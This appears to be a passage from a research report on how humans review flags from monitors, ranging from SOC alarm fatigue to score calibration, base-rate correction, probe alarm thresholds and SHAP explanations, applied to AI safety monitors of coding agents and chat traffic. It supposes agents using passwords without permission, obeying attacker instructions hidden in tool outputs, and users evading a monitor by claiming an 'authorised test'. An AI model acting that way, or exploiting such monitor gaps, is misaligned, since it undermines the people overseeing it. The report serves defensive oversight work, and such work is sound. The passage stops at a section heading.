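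How people respond to an alarm seems to depend a great deal on whether they can check it. *A Controlled Experiment* reviews several older studies in which researchers told operators that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and the operators followed it at roughly matching rates. When operators knew that a system was unreliable, they checked its alarms more often. When they had too little information to check the alarms, they tended to obey all of them or ignore all of them. This is a strong reason to send evidence about the case with a flag, even if that evidence doesn't explain how the monitor works.

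Results from other fields are mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers responded less to collision warnings that were often false, and others in which the rate of false warnings made little difference. Hospital results are more negative. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts, 30 of which found mainly negative effects, and reports that staff sometimes switched alarms off on purpose. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* reports that 93% of nurses in one study said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms, though this figure is based on nurses' own accounts and not on a count of ignored alarms.

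### What analysts say they want from explanations

Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 security analysts and interviewed 24, all with at least a year's experience in a security operations center (SOC). They recruited partly by snowball sampling, in which participants pass the invitation to colleagues, so well-connected analysts may be over-represented. The survey included screenshots of dashboards with feature scores, confidence levels and attack timelines. Some interviewees also judged sample explanations that a GPT model had written.

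The interviewees mostly wanted a short summary, signs of compromise such as a known malicious web address, and a recommended next step. They rarely mentioned using charts of feature contributions or measures of the model's uncertainty while working through a live queue. One said, "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations." A manager who saw a confidence score of 92% wanted to know which logs or past incidents it was based on. Junior analysts preferred brief output, while senior analysts who hunt for hidden attacks wanted to see more of the model's workings. Only four of the 24 interviewees held such senior roles, so the evidence for their preference is limited.

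Rastogi and colleagues illustrate what the analysts were missing with a failed attempt to log in to a machine as "admin". A typical attribution would highlight "invalid user", "admin" and the internet address. In the version the researchers prefer, the analyst learns that this machine has no user called admin, that the same address has tried other machines, and that it matches a known attack campaign. They call this a better explanation, but nearly all of it is case evidence. When analysts ask for explanations, they may often want facts that they would otherwise have to look up.

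These are stated preferences, often given while looking at a screenshot, and people can like a dashboard that doesn't make them more accurate. Rastogi and colleagues also found that participants were willing to accept output from less accurate systems if the explanation seemed relevant and was backed by evidence. They present this as a sign of what builds trust, but it could equally be a warning of automation bias, since reviewers should trust an inaccurate monitor less.

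The researchers also plot a curve on which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls with too much. They made it by turning interview remarks into trust scores from 1 to 5, so it summarises analysts' opinions and doesn't measure their decisions. They report that their own design cut the average time per alert from 4.1 minutes to 3.3, but they don't say how many analysts took part or how they ran the comparison, so this is weak evidence. Only controlled trials can show whether the explanations that analysts ask for improve their decisions.

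### What carries over to AI monitors

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to AI monitoring because it covers language models that read security data. It draws on interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. One SOC manager described a model that kept flagging the nightly backups, because a large encrypted transfer at night looks just like data theft. The model needed the backup schedule to tell the two apart, though a language model can write a fluent reason for such a flag without it. About half the participants attributed unreliable output to missing context, and some blamed their own SOCs for not supplying it. Participants also worried that people who rely on models will miss real attacks. These are practitioners' impressions, and Thurner and colleagues did not test the models.

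Harmless activity will almost certainly set off many AI monitor alerts too. Staff tests caused many of the alerts from OpenAI's coding-agent monitor, much as hired testers set off millions in Illinois. How easily a reviewer can clear these alerts depends on whom they can ask. Analysts in an in-house SOC can ask a colleague, while those in a hired SOC see only what the customer chooses to share. Reviewing a company's own agents is like working in-house, and reviewing customers' conversations is more like working for a hired SOC.

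Exclusions are also dangerous for AI monitors. An AI company might respond to false flags on legitimate security work by stopping its monitor from flagging any session that the user describes as an authorised test. Anyone can type that description, just as any attacker can choose a file name. An exclusion tied to a verified account would be much harder to abuse.

Other findings apply less well to AI monitoring. A security analyst may have only the name of a filter and some encrypted traffic, whereas the reviewer of a flagged conversation has readable text. The reviewer can often see at once what triggered the flag, so explaining the match helps less than it would in a SOC. This advantage shrinks in an agent session of several hundred steps, where the reviewer needs help finding the passage that triggered the flag.

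True cases may also be far rarer in AI monitoring than in network security. The Illinois centre recorded 227 successful attacks in 20 years, enough for its analysts to learn what one looks like. OpenAI's reviewers have yet to see a true flag of the highest severity from real work. In an experiment by Dutt and colleagues, people trained on alerts that were 52% real later judged a new set better than people trained on alerts that were 12% real. A reviewer who has seen only false flags may therefore be poorly prepared for a true one, whatever the justification contains.

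The biggest difference between a SOC and AI safety review is how easily the truth can be established afterwards. A SOC can often find out whether an attacker got in, although the Illinois investigations took 53 days on average and a quarter of the alerts stayed unexplained. Someone reviewing an AI monitor's flags frequently has to judge intent as well. A user who asks about lethal doses may be a nurse or a poisoner, and the conversation may read the same either way. An agent that uses a password without permission may have been clumsily trying to finish its task or pursuing some other goal. The company may never learn which, and then it can't be sure whether the reviewer was right.

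## Scores and severity ratings as a justification

A score is the shortest justification a monitor can send, and a classifier can provide little else. OpenAI's moderation service, which developers use to screen text and images, returns a number between 0 and 1 for each kind of harm. OpenAI describes this number as the model's confidence and suggests human-review queues as one use for it. A score of 0.95 means a 95% chance that the flag is right only if the score is calibrated and harm is as common in the reviewer's traffic as in the data behind the score. The second condition almost never holds, but a reviewer will naturally read 0.95 as a 95% chance.

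### Measuring calibration

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) writes calibration as P(Y = 1 | s) = s, which means that among items with score s, the share that have the condition (Y = 1) is also s. The paper also points out that calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. A monitor that gave every conversation the base rate as its score would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help a reviewer choose which flag to open.

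To measure calibration, a team sorts labelled test items into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its items that are harmful. Here is an invented example with 1,000 items:

| Range of scores | Items | Average score | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 700 | 0.05 | 5% | 0 points |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.60 | 40% | 20 points |
| 0.8 to 1 | 100 | 0.95 | 70% | 25 points |

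The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of items in its bin. Here it is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 25, or 6.5 percentage points. This average understates the error reviewers face, because they see only the flagged items, and in the top bin the score is off by 25 points. The problem is worse on live traffic, where nearly all items are harmless and score close to 0. The average error could be tiny there even if the scores on flagged items were badly wrong.

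*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares 13 guard models, which are language models trained to label text safe or unsafe. Averaged over seven test sets, their calibration errors ranged from 8.75% to 25.8%. One of the models, WildGuard, had an error of 2.1% on a set of chatbot answers but 23.8% on a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as "how to kill a mosquito". The false flags in a review queue are probably more like those prompts than the chatbot answers.

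A score can also reflect the wrong piece of text. In another test from *Safety Reconstructed*, guard models had to judge only a chatbot's answer. The researchers paired the same safe answer with a safe question and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe question, Qwen3Guard's estimate that the answer was unsafe rose by 39 percentage points on average. If that increase triggered a flag, the reviewer would find nothing wrong with the answer.

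### Recalibrating with a temperature

Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct scores that are too extreme. It works like this:

1. The team collects items with known labels that it did not use to train the monitor.
2. It converts each score to odds and takes the natural logarithm. A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, and the logarithm of 19 is 2.94.
3. It divides every logarithm by the same number, the temperature, and picks the temperature that makes the resulting probabilities fit the labels best.
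4. It converts the results back to probabilities. With a temperature of 2, 2.94 becomes 1.47, which means odds of about 4.4 to 1 and a probability of 0.81.

In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), applying a single temperature to a guard model for text and images cut its calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%. Fitting the temperature requires labelled data, which teams may not have for real user inputs (*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, 2024). Reviewers' past decisions could provide labels, but only for items that the monitor flagged.

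Good calibration also helps a team decide which cases need human review. *UniGuard* (2026) tested a guard model that decides a case alone when its confidence is high enough and otherwise refers it to a person or a stronger model. Training the model with a method that improved calibration raised the share of cases it decided alone from about two fifths to about three quarters.

Temperature scaling cannot separate items that have the same score. A reasoning model tested in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* gave 99.8% of items a score of practically 0 or 1, so there was almost nothing to rescale. Temperature scaling also never moves a score across 0.5. When harm is rare, the correct probability for an item scored 0.95 may be far below 0.5, which requires a different correction.

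### Correcting for the base rate

Developers usually train monitors on data with a much higher proportion of harmful examples than real traffic, because a monitor would learn slowly if only one example in a thousand were harmful. *Safety Reconstructed* describes a guard model trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. Its score converts directly to the probability that an item is unsafe only if half of all items are unsafe. Alfano and colleagues gave harmful and harmless passages equal weight when they trained their hacking probe, which should affect its scores in much the same way.

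Suppose a monitor trained on half harmful and half harmless examples gives a conversation a score of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1 that it is harmful. Because the training examples were evenly split, these odds mean that such a score is 19 times as common among harmful conversations as among harmless ones. If one deployed conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the odds of harm before seeing the score are 1 to 999. The corrected odds are 19 × 1/999, or about 0.019, which is a probability of about 1.9%.

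Counting gives the same answer. A million conversations would include 1,000 harmful and 999,000 harmless ones. If 1.9% of the harmful ones and 0.1% of the harmless ones score about 0.95, then 19 harmful conversations and 999 harmless ones get that score.

The general formula, which Flores and colleagues derive from Bayes' rule, is:

corrected odds = odds from the score × (deployment odds / training odds)

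The odds for a base rate b are b / (1 − b), and odds of o are a probability of o / (1 + o). Even a monitor with perfect calibration on its training data needs this correction, as *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows. The correction matters a great deal when harm is rare:

| Score after balanced training | 1 in 10 harmful | 1 in 1,000 harmful | 1 in 100,000 harmful |
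|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 68% | 1.9% | 0.02% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 50% | 1% |

Small differences between high scores can reflect large differences in the probability of harm. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, correcting for that base rate turns a score of 0.95 into a probability of 1.9% and a score of 0.999 into 50%. The correction doesn't change the order of the flags, so a team that uses scores only to sort its queue can skip it, but a team that shows reviewers a probability needs to make it. The corrected probabilities also depend on an accurate estimate of the base rate. When harm is rare and the estimate is ten times too high, most corrected probabilities will be nearly ten times too high as well.

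The same score cannot be the right probability of a violation both for a children's homework site and for a forum full of abuse, and this also limits what a supplier of scores can promise. Kivlichan, in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, announced that OpenAI's new scores more accurately represent the probability of a violation. That may be true on OpenAI's test data without being true on every site that uses the scores.

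### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that only the proportion of harmful items has changed, so harmful and harmless items must each still look as they did in training. *Shift Happens* (2021) separates this case from other kinds of change, such as concept shift, in which the link between an item's features and its label changes. For example, a company might rewrite its policy to ban conversations it used to allow, and a base-rate correction would not fix the resulting errors.

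The hacking probe's false positive rate varied widely between kinds of harmless traffic. Alfano and colleagues set a threshold to flag 1% of the harmless sessions in their validation data. At that threshold, the probe flagged 0.09% of ordinary coding sessions but 2% of harmless requests about cybersecurity. The comparison is rough because sessions and requests are different units. But if both kinds of traffic had the same base rate of harmful items, and the probe caught the same share of them, the odds that a flag was right would be about twenty times higher for ordinary coding than for cybersecurity.

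The second stage of a cascade also violates the assumption, because the harmless conversations it receives are the ones the first stage wrongly flagged. Its score would still be too high after a base-rate correction. The safest remedy is to measure how often flags are correct in the queue that reviewers see.

### When a probe's score can support an alarm

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, asks what a team must show before it uses a probe's score to raise alarms. The team must first specify eight things: what the score predicts, what information a competing monitor can use, which cases count as separate, when the probe reads the model, what counts as one alarm, which monitor the probe must outperform, how to set the threshold, and what burden alarms impose. The evidence can then support one of three claims. The weakest is that the probe ranks new cases well. A stronger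 claim is that it adds something to a good text-only monitor. The strongest is that the alarm rule works, which requires a threshold fixed in advance, enough test cases, and an acceptable rate of false alarms on new data.

Ranking is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Gao tried monitors in four settings:

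| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Cases caught at the 5% false-alarm setting | Strongest claim that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.96 | 64% | Adds to a text monitor |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 0.93 | 72% | Adds to a text monitor |
| Whether an agent will obey an attacker's instruction hidden in a tool's output | 0.92 | 0% | Ranks cases |
| Whether a web-browsing agent will fail its task | 0.87 | No threshold possible | Ranks cases |

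The first two rows show a probe combined with a text monitor, and the last two show a probe alone. No alarm rule met the standard for the strongest claim. In the third setting, the probe with the best ranking caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once, and the main probe caught two. Gao set thresholds for 10% false alarms, but the main probe raised false alarms in 19% of the test cases and the text monitor in 20%, so the problem was not specific to probes.

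The fourth setting failed earlier because it had too little data. If a threshold would wrongly flag 5% of harmless cases, the chance that it flags none of 59 independent harmless cases is 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5%. A team therefore needs at least 59 such cases to be 95% confident that a threshold meets a 5% limit. Gao had 23, too few even for a 10% limit, and set no threshold. For the 0.1% false positive rate in the earlier example of 10 million conversations, a team would need about 3,000 cases.

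Probes may still be useful despite these results. Adding the probe raised the share of high-stakes requests caught from 38% to 64% at the 5% setting. Gao's bar was also high, at 80% of cases caught, and both agent tests used one small model. But a high AUROC doesn't justify showing reviewers a score as if it were the chance of harm.

### How likely harm must be before a reviewer acts

A corrected probability of 1.9% might seem low enough to dismiss. Whether it is depends on the cost of being wrong. If p is the probability of harm, dismissing the flag has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss, and escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Escalation is therefore the better choice when p is above:

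cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, and the reviewer should dismiss the flag. If a miss is a thousand times as bad, the threshold is about 0.1%, and the reviewer should treat the same flag as urgent.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) applied the 1/11 threshold to a public dataset of network traffic. It compared three ways of presenting an alert in simulation, using a fixed rule in place of each analyst. The baseline rule escalated alerts with a raw score of at least 0.5. A second rule, meant to represent analysts who trust raw confidence too much, required 0.7. The proposed rule used calibrated scores and the 1/11 threshold. With one of the two detection models, the proposed rule cut missed attacks from 27,400 under the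 baseline to 77, while false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007.

Chowdhury and Tanvir credit their results to the combination of calibrated confidence and a threshold based on costs. But lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.09 would reduce misses even with raw scores, and they did not test raw scores at 0.09, so the benefit of calibration is unknown. They also propose a safety rule that escalates uncertain alerts below the threshold. The rule defines "uncertain" as a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, which is always above 0.09, so it could never have changed a decision. The simulation supports the arithmetic of the threshold but provides no evidence about how analysts respond to a score, and a proposed study with 40 people is left for future work.

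### Probability and severity

How much a miss matters depends on severity, which is how bad the harm would be if the flag were right. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes filters that score probability and severity separately. In a sample result, a response has a 0.95 probability of being dangerous content but a severity of only 0.43, which counts as medium. The filters in Google's *Safety settings* block content by probability alone. In that guide's example, "The robot punched me" may be more likely to count as unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though a reader might consider the second more severe.

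A score's name can mislead reviewers about what it measures. Amazon Web Services returns a "severity score" from 0 to 1, but its *Score definitions* explains that the score measures how strongly the text matches the check's definition. A clear but petty insult could presumably get a 1, and a reviewer who took the name literally would treat the insult as extremely serious.

Other monitors merge the two into a single number. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes a guard for coding agents in which a language model rates the risk of unclear actions from 0 to 100. One test action is reading a file called .env.example, which looks like a leak of secrets but is harmless.

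Combining probability and severity into one score can hide which cases are urgent. Suppose a monitor multiplies the probability of a violation by its severity on a scale of 0 to 100. In one session, the agent that opened credentials.env has a 90% chance of having broken the project's rules, but the file holds a dummy password, so the severity is 5. In another, there is a 5% chance that the agent sent a live customer-database password to an outside server, but the severity is 90. Both sessions get a risk score of 4.5. The first can wait and may need only a note to the people who train the model. In the second, someone should immediately check where the password went and perhaps change it.

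A language model that gives a single risk score may not have calculated it from a probability and a severity, so the reviewer can't recover either from the score. Separate ratings for the two are better, provided each has a clear meaning. The probability should refer to a named event, such as "the agent used a password without permission". The severity rating should include any condition it depends on, such as "severe if the password is live", because the monitor may not know whether it is.

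### Showing how often similar flags were right

A team with enough past reviews can replace the raw score with a sentence such as "of the last 200 flags like this, 12 were upheld". This 6% rate needs no base-rate correction because it comes from the queue itself. The counts also show reviewers how much evidence is behind the rate. Twelve out of 200 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 10%, which reviewers could not tell from "6.0%" alone.

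For the credentials file, the whole line might read: "The agent opened credentials.env. Reviewers upheld 12 of the last 200 flags like this. This is severe if the password is live, which I have not yet checked." The reviewer then knows to check the password first.

The team has to define "like this", for example as flags from the same monitor, for the same kind of harm and in the same score range. A narrower definition makes the past flags more relevant but leaves fewer of them. The count should restart when the monitor changes. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation scores and warns that rules based on those scores may need recalibration.

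"Upheld" means only that a reviewer agreed with the flag. Showing a low rate could also cause a cry-wolf effect, which would lower the rate further. To guard against this, a team could have reviewers judge some flags without seeing the rate, then compute the rate from those flags. Trials described later in the report examine how much reviewers rely on a displayed score.

Rare and severe flags need the most care. By the same arithmetic as in Gao's test, a run of 59 false flags is compatible with one flag in 20 being real. That chance is far too high to ignore when the flag is for a possible leak of live customer data, but a reviewer who reads that none of the last 59 flags were upheld may conclude that the next one is false too.

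## How SHAP explains an alert

A score does not show which part of a case raised it. In intrusion detection, the usual way to find out is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divides one score among the model's features. A feature here is a named column in a table, such as the number of packets sent or the length of a connection. SHAP dates from 2017, but it uses a method from game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley developed in the early 1950s to split a payout among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the features are the players, and the payout is the amount by which this score exceeds the average score.

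### The Shapley value

Suppose an intrusion detector gives a group of connections a score of 0.50, when its average score is 0.02. The detector uses two features. Feature A is the number of connections to the same machine in two seconds, and feature B is the share of those connections that ended in an error. Both are high for this group.

To measure what A contributed, one would like to run the model without it, but most models cannot take a blank. SHAP therefore fills the gap with values of A from other cases, called the background data, and averages the resulting scores. Doing this for every combination gives four numbers:

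| Real values the model receives | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02 |
| A only | 0.10 |
| B only | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.50 |

A's contribution depends on whether it comes before or after B. If A comes first, it raises the score from 0.02 to 0.10, a gain of 0.08. If it comes after B, it raises the score from 0.06 to 0.50, a gain of 0.44. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, so A's share is 0.26. B gains 0.04 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second, so its share is 0.22. The two shares add up to 0.48, the full rise from 0.02 to 0.50.

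With more features the method is the same. It takes every possible order, notes how much the score changes when the feature joins those already present, and averages the changes. In symbols, the share of feature i among n features is:

φ(i) = sum over every set S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the average score when the model receives the real values of only the features in S, and |S| is the number of features in S. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, this proportion is always 1/2, as in the example.

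The shares don't show how much of this alert's score comes from the combination of A and B. Alone, A adds 0.08 and B adds 0.04, which would bring the score only to 0.14. The other 0.36 comes from their interaction, and the formula splits it equally between them. An analyst who finds a harmless reason for the errors, such as a broken server, might subtract B's 0.22 and conclude that a score of 0.28 remains. But the average score without B's real value is 0.10.

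### What the analyst sees

On screen, the result is often a waterfall chart. It would start at 0.02, rise by a bar of 0.26 for A and another of 0.22 for B, and end at 0.50. Real detectors use dozens of features, so many tools show only the largest shares. Eriksson and Grov (2022), in *Towards XAI in the SOC*, gave analysts this table for an alert about an attacker looking for open entry points in a network:

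| Feature | Value | Importance | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| proto | ipv6-no | 0.18 | No next header for IPv6 |
| sttl | 254 | 0.14 | Time-to-live from source to destination |
| swin | 0 | 0.09 | TCP window size announced by the source |

The analysts also saw an alert from a hand-written rule, titled "Reconnaissance with nmap's SYN SCAN" (nmap is a scanning tool). The rule fires when one address sends more than 50 connection requests in a second. Someone who knows networks can work with either alert, but only the rule's alert states what happened.

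### TreeSHAP and LIME

The number of feature sets doubles with every added feature. A detector with 41 features, as in one common intrusion dataset, has about 2.2 trillion sets, too many to go through for each alert. TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values quickly for models built from decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. It follows all the sets down each tree together, counting how many go each way at every branch, then adds up the results for all the trees. With some tree models, the software divides the logarithm of the odds among the features instead of the probability, so an analyst shouldn't assume that a share of 0.26 means 26 percentage points.

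For other models, SHAP usually has to estimate the shares from a sample of feature sets.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) instead makes many altered copies of a single case, has the model score each one, and fits a simple formula to those scores, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily. The weights in the formula are the explanation. For the example above, LIME might show that both A and B raise the score. The weights don't necessarily add up to the model's actual score, and they depend on how much the copies differ from the original.

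Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, compared the two methods on a public set of card transactions, 3.49% of them fraudulent. They trained several kinds of model and timed one explanation for each:

| Model | SHAP, 600 background cases | SHAP, 4,000 background cases | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3.8 s | 26 s | 4.4 s |
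| Neural network | 6.3 s | 34 s | 4.4 s |
| Random forest | 23 s | 222 s | 4.6 s |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 120 s | 242 s | 5.2 s |

At 120 seconds per flag, one such machine would need two weeks to explain one day's 10,090 flags in the earlier example. The last two models consist of decision trees, so TreeSHAP would almost certainly have been much faster, but Psychoula and colleagues deliberately used methods that treat any model as a black box.

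Their evidence on reliability is weaker. They took the ten most important features in a logistic regression, a simple model with readable weights, as the correct answer. For a single transaction, SHAP's top ten for the other supervised models shared eight features with that list, and LIME's shared seven. But the logistic regression was a poor fraud detector, with an AUROC of 0.53, barely above guessing. A better model may rely on different features, in which case a faithful explanation of it should differ from the list. SHAP's top ten for an autoencoder, a network that looks for unusual transactions without using fraud labels, shared only four features with the list, about as many as two random lists of ten from the 24 features would share.

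LIME had a more definite problem because many of the columns held categories, such as card type, and altering them left large gaps between LIME's simple formula and the model's real output. Psychoula and colleagues preferred SHAP with 600 background cases. They described its running time as close to LIME's, which is true for logistic regression but clearly false for gradient-boosted trees.

### Why the shares can mislead

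The shares depend on the background data. Suppose a team compares the alert with confirmed scans instead of ordinary traffic. Nearly all scans make many connections, so filling in A from the background hardly changes the score. The four averages might become 0.30 with neither real value, 0.32 with A, 0.48 with B and 0.50 with both. A's share would then drop from 0.26 to 0.02, and B's would be 0.18. Both sets of shares are correct, because the first explains how the alert differs from ordinary traffic and the second how it differs from a typical scan, so an analyst can't interpret the shares without knowing which background data the team used.

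Psychoula and colleagues found this in practice when they compared a transaction first with normal transactions and then with fraudulent ones. The explanations for logistic regression and single decision trees stayed fairly consistent, while those for random forests, boosted trees and neural networks changed more. The team saw no obvious reference point for fraud.

Correlated features can also make SHAP's explanations change when a model is retrained. Intrusion datasets often contain near-duplicate features, such as the error rates of connections to one machine and to one service. A model can use either feature, or a mixture of both, with the same accuracy, and SHAP's credit shifts to whichever the model uses. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026) retrained a detector on five overlapping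 portions of its data and compared SHAP's rankings of the features. Across all features the rankings were similar, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.94, where 1 means the same order. The correlations were only 0.57 to 0.66 among a group of new features, some of which were computed from the same packet sizes. These rankings are averaged over many cases, so the shares of credit for a single alert could vary more.

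SHAP can give an analyst different explanations for the same type of attack when applied to two accurate models. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement*, Ayan, Rashid and colleagues (2026) trained two neural networks on the same data, and both reached 99% accuracy. For attacks that flood a server, SHAP ranked an error rate as the most important feature in one network and whether the user had logged in as the most important in the other. Part of the difference may come from SHAP itself, since the researchers had software trouble and used different versions of SHAP for the two networks.

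Other attribution methods add to the disagreement. In *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification*, Kalakoti, Vaarandi and colleagues (2025) scored several of them on intrusion alerts, and DeepLIFT, a method designed for neural networks, did better than SHAP. When two charts conflict, analysts can rarely tell which one to believe.

Even a stable share describes only the model. In the scan in the table above, the time-to-live of 254 reflects the sender's software and how many routers the packet has passed through. It did not cause the scan, and it may separate attacks from normal traffic in one dataset merely because of how someone generated the attacks. Bouke and colleagues cite an audit of another popular dataset in which labelling faults made some attacks recognisable from a single feature, such as a connection length of zero.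 SHAP would give that feature a large share. A developer could then find the fault and repair the data, but an analyst with a live alert would learn nothing about the attack.

SHAP's limits matter even more when someone faces an accusation. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vela and Pellicer, 2026) proposes that investigators use SHAP in reports that could support expert testimony in court, but it warns that SHAP values are not causal and cannot prove intent.

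### Evidence from intrusion detection

Researchers have built many explanation tools for security analysts but have seldom tested them with analysts. In *SoK*, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 papers on explainable machine learning in security and classified 75 of them. Of those 75, 58% were meant to help the people who use a model's output, but only 14% included a user study.

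Bouke and colleagues give a much more encouraging figure, writing that rule-based explanations raised the rate at which analysts validated alerts from 61% to 94%. They credit this to Mahbooba, Timilsina and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) to Enhance Trust Management in Intrusion Detection Systems*, but neither number appears in that paper, and the study did not measure analysts. Mahbooba and colleagues trained a decision tree on a simulated network dataset from the late 1990s, ranked its features, turned its branches into readable rules, and compared its accuracy with that of two other kinds of model. One rule classifies traffic as malicious if there were at least 80 connections to the same machine in two seconds and a status code is below a certain value. Mahbooba and colleagues reasonably argue that such rules are easy to understand, but they did not show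 them to anyone. The figure should not be used as evidence for explanations of any kind. Even if it were real, it would be weak evidence about SHAP, because a readable rule is very different from a list of shares.

*An Explainable AI-Based Alert Triage Framework for Security Operations Centres* (Poinkar and Kazi, 2026) reports timing 24 analysts. They averaged 47 seconds per alert with only a label, 15 seconds with SHAP, and 8 seconds when they also saw a sentence saying which changed values would have led to a less serious label. The paper reports that accuracy improved as well. A sixfold gain in speed needs much stronger evidence than the paper provides. Each analyst used all three displays, and the paper doesn't give the order, so some of the gain could be practice if everyone started with the bare label. A third of the alerts were "borderline", and the paper doesn't say who decided the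 right answer for those. Its references are also unreliable. To support a claim that analysts lose accuracy after 90 minutes of heavy alerts, it cites an article about companies adopting generative AI.

Ayan and colleagues asked 15 cybersecurity specialists in Bangladesh to work through a case and then rate the system's trustworthiness, reliability and usability on five-point scales. The study had no comparison group without SHAP. The ratings can show whether participants liked the system, but nobody checked whether they judged any alerts correctly, so the ratings can't show whether their trust was justified. The SHAP charts in the paper also summarise 100 test cases at once, whereas an analyst has to decide about one. The researchers acknowledge that they relied on self-reports and plan to measure behaviour in future.

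*PROVEX* (2025) claims in its title to enhance analysts' trust, but its evidence of usefulness is feedback from peers and the researchers' own analysis.

Eriksson and Grov's interviews are more informative, though they cover only ten people at one security operations centre and alerts about a single type of attack. The participants saw no time advantage in either the rule-based alert or the machine-learning alert, and thought the machine-learning alert required more knowledge. One person said that SHAP and LIME showed values "I never would have thought of checking", which could speed up the work. Many wanted to know more about the model than either method provided. When asked what makes a good alert, they mentioned the layout of the network, earlier analyses of the same kind of alert, and how often the rule or model had been right before, most of which SHAP cannot compute.

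Most analysts in *Survey Perspective* (2025) had not yet adopted tools with built-in explanations but were very interested in seeing each feature's contribution. But the interviews by Rastogi and colleagues suggested that people may want such charts in principle and have no time for them during triage. Ndichu and colleagues add that explanations often don't correspond to the concepts analysts work with. None of these studies shows whether attributions improve decisions, though the controlled trials in the next section come closer.

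### When the input is a transcript

Attribution works best when each column means something to the reader. Psychoula and colleagues used only 24 of the 433 columns in their fraud data, largely because the others lacked descriptions that would make an explanation understandable. A transcript has no columns. A program can treat each word as a feature, but the word alone doesn't show where it appeared, and "password" in a user's question is different evidence from "password" in an error message.

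Words also depend on each other far more than most columns do. In the sentence "The owner did not approve this transfer", the words "not" and "approve" raise the score only when they appear together, so the Shapley formula may give each a similar positive share. A reviewer who sees "approve" high on a list of suspicious words could easily conclude that approval was the problem.

SHAP has no natural background value for a missing word. Deleting the word can leave a broken sentence, and replacing it at random can produce nonsense. The monitor was trained on little text like that, so its scores there may be erratic, and SHAP calculates each word's share from those scores. Tables have a milder version of this problem, because random values can produce network traffic that could not exist.

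SHAP also requires a lot of computation when the monitor is a language model. If SHAP estimated the shares from 1,000 altered copies of each flagged transcript, the monitor would have to read about 10 million extra transcripts a day for the 10,090 flags in the earlier example, roughly as many as there were conversations. An activation probe scores every token without this extra work, but those scores have their own problems, which a later section covers.

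Suppose a company pays for the computation anyway, and the monitor flags an agent that opened credentials.env. SHAP assigns 0.34 to "credentials", 0.21 to ".env" and 0.12 to "password". The reviewer learns that the flag has to do with a credentials file, which was already clear from the command. The scores don't show what the agent did wrong. If the offence was that the agent never asked for permission, they can't show it, because SHAP assigns no share to words that aren't in the transcript.

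Explanations make more sense when the features are larger units. In *PROVEX*, the features are events on a computer, such as one program starting another. Its sample explanation lists a web server starting a command shell, the shell reading the system's password file, and the shell then connecting to an outside address. This list is close to an account of the attack because each item is something that happened.

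A monitor of coding agents could do the same with the agent's actions, removing one command and its output at a time and scoring the session again. It would have to score a 300-step session 300 more times, so this would suit a handful of serious flags better than a whole queue. The results could mislead when two commands are suspicious only together, or when either alone would be enough to raise the flag. In the credentials example, though, they would point the reviewer to the command that opened the file.

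## Trials of explanations in alert review and fraud detection

To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to compare people who see a score and an explanation with people who see only the score. Some well-known studies skip this comparison. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a study in which five anaesthetists had to spot patients at risk of low blood oxygen during surgery. They did better with a model's risk score and SHAP values than with neither, but the score alone may explain the whole improvement.

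The three studies below tested whether people reviewing alerts make better decisions with attributions than with the score alone, which is the right comparison. None found a significant improvement.

### Students checking a classifier's alerts

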